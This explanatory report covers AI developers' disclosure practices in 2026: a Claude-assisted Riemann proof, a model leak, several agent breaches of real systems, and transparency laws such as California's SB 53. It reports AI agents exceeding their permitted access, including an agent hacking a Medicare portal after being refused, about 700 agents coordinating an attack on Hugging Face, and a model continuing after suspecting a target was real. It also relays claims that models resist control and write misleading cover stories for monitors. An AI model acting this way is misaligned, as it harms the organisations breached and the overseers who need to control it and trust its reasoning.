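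The certificate verifies the theorem but contains no evidence about Claude, since Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from anyone. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This remarkable claim may well be true, since a proof of this length is hard to imagine without an AI system. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the work to see how much depended on Alpöge's guidance, or how often Claude would fail on a problem of similar difficulty.

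People also disagree about how much the proof implies about Claude's other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who compared the news to a company announcing a huge stockpile of enriched uranium. The article itself is more cautious. It suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding.

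Outsiders had not expected the result. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, the famous group that includes this one, would be solved by the end of the year. Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic may have been surprised too. On August 10, 2026, it reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased Claude had raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. It may have been right about that if the November proof used other techniques, but a reader of the post would hardly have expected a full proof about three months later.

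Alpöge says that he texted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the proof late on a Sunday night, and suggests that he waited to publish until Anthropic's shares had started trading that Thursday, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This timing does not easily fit the simple theory of disclosure, under which a seller with impressive news should want buyers to hear it before they pay. However, no outsider had yet checked the proof, and the rules on what a company may say around a share sale could also have encouraged silence. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait any longer, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports.

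### What employees told Axios

Four days after the proof appeared, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Some employees want to confine future models to internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

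According to these sources, the models have been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests. The sources also say that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. That claim goes further than OpenAI's published findings on Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but found no sign of it concealing the steps of a hard task.

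The companies did not deny the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work or show restraint even at a cost to its competitive position. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

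The article names none of its sources, which is understandable because they are employees who risk their jobs. Two dozen people are less likely to be wrong than one, but people who agree to talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. The article gives no test results or failure rates for the models, so a reader can't tell whether "impossible to control" refers to a single incident or a consistent pattern.

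The claim about a gap has the best support, because anyone can see the mathematics that unreleased models have produced. The claim that the models resist control has less support, though Mills points out that unreleased models were also behind the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The claim that models invent cover stories rests only on what the sources said. Testimony from employees could strengthen it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Representative Greg Casar of Texas said after the article appeared that Americans deserve to hear from the employees directly.

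### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Sceptics have suspected since GPT-2 that developers warn about their models in order to advertise them. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" implies that it is extremely capable, and a company that wants investors has a reason to let them draw that conclusion. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra in August and put the model on the market in September, which fits this suspicion. Mathematicians have a similar complaint about how companies publicise mathematical results, and AGMAI strongly recommended that AI companies not use such results to promote their models.

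Farrell and Gibbons's argument suggests a way to test the charge. A warning that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of real concern, because a developer with a harmless model could issue it too. Warnings are harder to fake when the developer has to give up something it values. By this standard, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the August warning, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. The August warning also involved some sacrifice, since OpenAI interrupted its own work. GPT-2 is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI had no product to sell and so gave up little by waiting.

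However, losing money by holding back a model isn't conclusive evidence that a developer is being cautious. A short delay may bring enough publicity to make up for the lost revenue, and outsiders can't see how much money a company gave up. A developer may also shelve a model because it works badly and describe the decision as caution. The fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra would put customers off, so commercial and safety reasons may have favoured the same decision.

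Outside tests are a better guide to whether a warning is true. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, which gives OpenAI's concern some support. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that OpenAI's agents can do real damage, because the target was an actual company.

The employees' comments to Axios are also hard to explain as marketing, since the employees accused executives of being out of touch with the risks and said they feared the companies would put profit first. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning the article appeared, according to IBTimes UK. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, so the fall is poor evidence that alarm drives investors away, but it doesn't support the idea that alarm attracts them either.

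A warning can be sincere and still help sales. OpenAI's staff may have believed the company's warnings about Astra while its sales team welcomed the attention. Customers and regulators need to know whether the danger is real, and the company's motives are only indirect evidence of that.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that it can limit misuse. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, every attacker who gains access to it immediately becomes more dangerous, while repairs take time. Letting defenders use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives them a head start. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't undo attacks people have already carried out with it or recall weights it has published.

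A related worry is that thieves could learn from an announcement which company has an exceptional model, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards. Details of a safeguard can also help people get around it, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits on Fable 5. These are stronger reasons to withhold technical details than to conceal that a model exists, since a capable intelligence service will presumably assume that the leading companies have something worth stealing.

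Merely learning that something is possible can help a developer's rivals. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI took on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. Those researchers were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, and in September it announced a solution first. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge had. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. Even if the denial is true, a rumour of progress was apparently enough to prompt OpenAI to compete for the solution.

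This gives a developer a private reason for secrecy. Secrecy could also serve the public if announcements push companies to train stronger models faster than they can make them safe. But a company could use the same argument to justify hiding almost any advance, including those the public most needs to know about.

### The case for openness

Openness lets other people find mistakes. The Lean communities could certify Alpöge's proof within a day because he had published all of it, but nobody could check OpenAI's September announcement of 100 solved problems. Openness also helps people prepare. If a bank knows what kinds of attack the next models can carry out, it can start to repair its systems.

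Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger, because a model used only internally can still escape its test environment or sabotage research. Both companies use unreleased models internally, and Anthropic conceded in its reply to Axios that this isn't automatically safe. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports a similar warning from researchers about testing and using these systems inside the companies. If developers take up the employees' suggestion and stop releasing their strongest models, outside testing will lose much of its value unless the testers are allowed inside the companies.

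Withholding a model may also be unfair. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to win scientific credit, find flaws in other people's software or speed up its own research, while everyone else works with weaker tools. Mathematicians were the first to face this problem, but it could arise in any field where a private model is far ahead of public ones.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer keeps secret. The danger of misuse can justify withholding a model's weights, access to its full abilities and the details of unrepaired software flaws, but it rarely justifies hiding that the model has those abilities, or keeping test results from a government institute that can protect them. A developer can also keep a document secret and later prove what it knew at a given date, by publishing a hash of the document at the time, which is a code computed from its text. The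 hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once the developer releases the document, anyone can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

None of these measures deals with the problem of rivals. A confidential report to a regulator would not have started a race over Navier-Stokes, but mathematicians and customers would have learned nothing from it.

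## Leaks and late disclosures

Developers don't always control when the public learns about a model. In 2026, a company published something by mistake, a source talked to a reporter, and an organisation that a model had broken into announced the break-in.

### The Claude Mythos leak

On March 26, 2026, *Fortune* told Anthropic that anyone could read a draft announcement of its most powerful model. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the content management system for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting, and often nobody had. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, had separately found the documents. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were unused images and logos, but they also included plans for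 a private retreat for European chief executives.

Anthropic restricted access the same day. It blamed "human error", said its AI tools had played no part, and described the files as early drafts that didn't involve customer data or its core systems. But old versions of the draft were still readable that night, according to iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a blog post by a developer who wanted to check that the leak was real. Anthropic answered the developer's warning within nine minutes and had fixed the problem by morning. The post also says that Anthropic created and last edited the draft on March 13, so it may have been exposed for almost two weeks.

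According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), there were two drafts, identical except that the model was named Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic had apparently been choosing between the names, and a subtitle in the Capybara draft still announced Claude Mythos.

Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called it the most capable model the company had built, with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". A small group of customers was already testing it.

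By 15:15 GMT the next day, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had fallen by about 5.5% each, and Tenable's by 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). Inshorts' *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* reports a 4.5% fall in a fund that tracks the industry. Bloomberg attributed the drop to *Fortune*'s article, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*. The bank Berenberg, however, expected incremental advances and pointed out that Claude could already look for security flaws in code.

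### Checking the drafts against the announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and published a system card the same day. The table compares both documents with the leaked drafts.

| Subject | Leaked drafts | Published in April |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Claude Mythos or Claude Capybara | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Meaning of the name | The "connective tissue" between ideas | Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" |
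| Place in the range | A new tier called Capybara, larger and more intelligent than Opus | A "Mythos-class" model, with no mention of Capybara |
| Scores compared with Opus 4.6 | "Dramatically higher" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | 77.8% against 53.4% on programming (SWE-bench Pro), 97.6% against 42.3% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, 94.5% against 91.3% on science questions (GPQA Diamond) |
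| Cybersecurity | Far ahead of any other AI model | Thousands of serious flaws found, including some in every major operating system and web browser |
| Cost | Very expensive to run and to use | $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, after initial free credits |
| Access | Early access for defenders, then gradual expansion | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations, with no plan for general release |

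The drafts were right that Anthropic had a model far better than Opus 4.6 at programming, and Berenberg's guess of incremental advances looked too low by April. But "dramatically" fits the 55-point gain on the Olympiad better than the 3-point gain on the science questions, where Opus 4.6 had left little room for improvement. Anthropic's system card also discloses details that readers need to judge the scores. For example, two of the three AI judges that marked the Olympiad proofs were Claude models, although the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

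The drafts were a less reliable guide to Anthropic's plans. They mentioned making the model more efficient "before any general release", but in April Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The company may have changed its mind after March 13, or it may not have decided when it wrote the drafts. It has since released Fable 5 to the public but, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, still limits the Mythos line to vetted security defenders and life scientists.

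A genuine leak shows what a company wrote, but not whether it is true. These drafts were meant for publication, so there is no reason to think they were more candid than the finished announcement. The claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other AI model in cybersecurity was Anthropic's own, and the leak added no evidence for it. The April announcement gave outsiders more to check, including three flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. Anthropic also published hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws. But the announcement's cybersecurity benchmark compares Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how far ahead of competitors Mythos was.

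The leak also came late. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, 30 days before *Fortune*'s article and 42 days before the announcement. The public learned of the model 12 days sooner because of the leak.

The leak evidently didn't give investors all the information they wanted. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that shares fell again after the official announcement, by 11.4% in one day for Zscaler and 7.5% for CrowdStrike, even though CrowdStrike was one of Anthropic's partners. Share prices fall for many reasons, and analysts had recently disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler.

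### Other ways unreleased models become known

Product code can also reveal a model. Days after the Mythos leak, the source code of Claude Code leaked online. *Fortune* (2026) reports that it contained further evidence of a model with the internal name Capybara. This was useful confirmation because it came from the product's software rather than a marketing draft. Paz, the researcher who had helped find the drafts, also thought that Anthropic would probably release "fast" and "slow" versions, but in April it announced one model at one price. The reports of a new tier called Capybara also proved wrong, although they accurately described what Anthropic had written.

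Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public testing site under a false name. In April 2025, a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a named developer, and later that month OpenRouter revealed that it was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Until then, users could only guess who had made it, and asking the model would have been an unreliable way to find out. Anyone can test such a model before its launch, so people can learn more about its abilities than they could from a codename.

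Reporters often learn about models from people inside the companies. In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed "Spud" and that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff it could "really accelerate the economy". Customers learn very little from a codename and a boast. The press report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was more useful because it gave a reason. Former employees may feel freer to talk than the current ones who spoke to Axios, but they don't know what has happened to the company's models since they left.

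### How long four incidents took to come out

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. They varied considerably in how long they took to find out and then to tell anyone.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | About September 24 |
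| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16 |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | By late July | Date unclear | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | End of July | Date unclear | September 18 |

The Medicare case has the most precise dates because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible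 for Medicare, on September 10. By Australian dates, the email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to find the incident, then waited at least 29 before telling the agency.

Services Australia confirmed the security flaw on September 15 and took the portal down that evening, at least 34 days after OpenAI learned of it. The portal stayed online during that time, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

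The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so the victim of an incident may also want to delay disclosure. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York.

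Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker, but according to the technical report it published in August, it traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By the end of July, OpenAI had publicly accepted that its models were responsible (SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* covered the admission).

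The remaining two cases allow a fairer comparison between companies because they share a cause. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking abilities for developers. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Irregular's explanation that its tests were meant to involve a fictional company, but the name it chose overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from this issue, and that Irregular told the developers in late July.

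Detection was slow for both Anthropic and Google. Constantin dates the tests to May, while Anthropic's disclosure covers events going back to April, so Anthropic's earliest breach was at least 91 days old when the public heard about it. After Irregular's warning, Anthropic published its account within days, on July 30, but Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

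### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that this had been the wrong decision. He says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company has learned it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. That seems right for a security flaw that is still open, because the agency could have taken the portal offline after a short warning while OpenAI worked out the rest.

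Google maintained that it had nothing it needed to disclose publicly. It said that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real, and that Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* adds that Google compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which an organisation invites security researchers to find flaws and report them. But these three companies hadn't authorised the test. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

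A company should generally warn victims more urgently when an incident does more harm, but the amount of harm is a poor guide to whether it should tell the public. This is because customers and regulators want to know what a model will do when a test goes wrong, and a harmless incident can show this as well as a damaging one. Google said that the model involved wasn't its newest but didn't name it, so a business that uses Gemini can't tell whether it uses that model.

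Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its incidents with Irregular. It said a misunderstanding had left the test systems connected to the internet while its models had been told they were in a simulation. Both explanations are consistent with Irregular's account. They cover how the models reached real systems, but not why nobody noticed for so long.

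OpenAI has since tried to shorten its delays. On September 16, it published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six cases it had not previously disclosed. OpenAI promises to report incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in the released emails. How much this helps will depend on who decides that an incident is ready.

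### What the incidents revealed about the models

Kwon told the inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated". The portal was an old system, and OpenAI already knew that its models could hack. It apparently hadn't expected an agent that was looking up statistics to hack the portal after being refused access. An operator who gives an agent a research task would not normally think to test it for hacking first. But this agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident doesn't show that a customer's agent would behave the same way.

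Irregular's tests assigned models to hack, and the developers learned by accident how their models behave when the target turns out to be real. Anews, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Gemini stopped when it realised the target was real, that Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting it was, and that OpenAI's model believed the target was part of the simulation. These accounts cover only a few runs and come partly from the companies themselves, so they can't establish which developer's models are safest. But they are relevant to UK AISI's doubt about Astra's simulated attacks, because they show that a model can break into a real company while believing it is in an exercise.

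The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could cooperate, an ability that is harder to find by testing one agent at a time. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In comments collected by Scimex, a science news site, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, warned against saying that the system had "gone rogue", since this suggests that it had developed a motive of its own. His caution is reasonable, but the evidence that the agents cooperated doesn't depend on their motives.

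Late disclosure also made these events look for weeks like independent failures at several companies. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be strong evidence of what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is better evidence of how the developers supervise a supplier. If all four companies had disclosed in late July, readers could have seen the common cause much sooner.

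### The incidents that can't be counted

Any measurement of these delays includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. Suppose ten incidents happen on January 1, and companies disclose six after 30 days, disclose two after 300 days and never disclose the other two. Someone who counts in June will find six incidents with an average delay of 30 days. Someone who counts a year after the incidents will find eight with an average delay of 97.5 days, and will still miss the two undisclosed ones. Measured delays therefore tend to be too short, especially for recent incidents.

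News coverage may overrepresent late disclosures, because a company that finds a problem and warns the victim the next day gives reporters less to write about than one that waits for months. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and most of these incidents have not become public stories. If it warned many of those organisations quickly, the Medicare case isn't typical.

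Sometimes a developer discloses an incident, but outsiders can't find out when. *Fortune* (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a German wiki the company's agents had hijacked, but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline in European law.

Victims can't be relied on to discover incidents that developers don't disclose. Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, but Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach if OpenAI hadn't written. In such cases, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, which the developer has to search. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the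 same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, just as the value of a test that finds no dangerous ability depends on how thorough the test was.

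## What the law makes developers disclose, and who checks

Developers in the United States long decided for themselves what to publish about a new model. California limited that choice with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law firm DLA Piper predicted in a note to clients, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), that the act would probably be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers when it took effect on January 1, 2026.

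Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the veto led to an expert working group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 details what developers must disclose, but it contains much less on how anyone will verify those disclosures.

### Which developers the law covers

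AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations comes under the law if an upgrade adds another 2 × 10²⁵. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

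Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A business that wants to know whether an update has made its programming assistant worse will learn little from a document written to meet this law.

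### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this counts as a report, so companies that already published detailed system cards could carry on much as before, but the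 law now requires them to keep disclosing this information.

The law doesn't require developers to disclose benchmark scores, the model's size or the name of the snapshot they tested. A developer could comply fully and still leave the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between the model evaluated and the model in use.

SB 53 also doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer writes its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, even though it may have an interest in avoiding one. It has to publish the test in its framework. The law refers to modified models, so a new system prompt, router or tool probably wouldn't require a report, even if it noticeably changed what the system could do.

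### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer trains a model in January, lets its staff use it from March, gives it to outside testers in May and releases it in July. The table shows when each duty first applies.

| Month | Stage | What the law requires | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training passes 10²⁶ operations | The company's framework must cover the model, and it can't make false statements about the model's catastrophic risks | Nobody has to learn that the model exists |
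| March | Staff use the model | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| May | Outsiders test the model | Nothing new, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it | Nobody new |
| July | Customers get access | A transparency report | The public |
| Later | The developer substantially modifies the model | A new transparency report | The public |

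The public may know nothing about this model for six months, and the law doesn't require a public report on it unless the developer releases it. Publishing a model's work doesn't count as deploying the model, so OpenAI could publish 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Alpöge could publish his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without the law requiring a transparency report on the models involved.

The state may not know much either. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. If summaries are sent every three months, that whole period could fall between two of them. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The Office of Emergency Services has to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

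### Incidents, redactions and false statements

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Few of the incidents of summer 2026 seem to fit the definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so the break-in would probably count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

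Even if it had counted, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI found the breach, up to 54 days after it happened. A developer that is slow to search its logs thus gets more time. But the 29 days or more that OpenAI then waited before telling the Australian agency would have been about twice the limit. (The report would also have gone to California, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to warn victims.)

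The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, didn't require actual harm in its definition of an incident, but left out cases where models deceive their developers.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly incident report that anonymises and combines the information. Readers may learn the number of incidents but not whose models caused them.

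Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A court could compare the two versions to see whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's management of it. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer ran one careless test and then claimed its model lacked a dangerous ability, good faith alone wouldn't protect it. A court would have to decide how much elicitation is reasonable, and the law sets no standard.

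### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only person able to tell the state what a developer's report left out. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but not proof.

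A developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports or punish the people who make them. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

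This protection doesn't cover talking to the press, so it wouldn't apply to what employees told Axios about unreleased models. It also excludes staff whose work doesn't involve risk, such as an engineer who happens to see a worrying log. California's general whistleblower law still protects those staff if they report a violation to the authorities.

### Penalties and the state's power to check

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its logs for incidents.

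In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer that advises officials on how to put SB 53 into practice. It doesn't assess which companies complied in the law's first year. It defends the law as a way of gathering evidence, and argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins made a similar case when the law passed, in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

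*Trust but Verify* also acknowledges that California will need to go beyond SB 53. Its summary recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The statute shows the need for more capacity to evaluate. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but no provision lets it test a model, inspect a developer's logs or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General could obtain such evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. *Trust but Verify* nevertheless states fairly confidently that the approach empowers government to verify companies' claims. Three people who worked on the paper understand the subject well but aren't detached from it. Its list of contributors discloses that one now works at the Office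 of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and the third, an adviser, at OpenAI.

### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to check. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, give technical information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. The developer must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model never put on the European market.

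Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information.

Whether a developer profits from hiding something depends partly on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and would lose $5 million in business by reporting an incident. A $1 million fine wouldn't make hiding it unprofitable, even if the authorities were certain to find out. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, would make hiding it unprofitable even if the chance of discovery were only 2%, because the expected fine would be $6 million. Damage to the developer's reputation may matter more than either fine, but it also depends on somebody finding out.

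The Trump administration has focused on removing rules it considers a burden on AI, while states have kept passing their own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of her state's RAISE Act with that of SB 53. The two laws now share important definitions. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds third-party audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

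The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the group, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin,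 2026).

| Regime | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, risk summaries, incidents | The public for frameworks and released models, the state for internal use and incidents | The Attorney General, by suing |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, evaluations, incidents, training data summary | Mainly the Commission, with some information for customers and the public | The Commission and experts it appoints |
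| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The state and the public | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as the other states | The state and the public | Outside auditors, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Evidence about internal controls | The auditor and a board committee | An auditor the developer hires |

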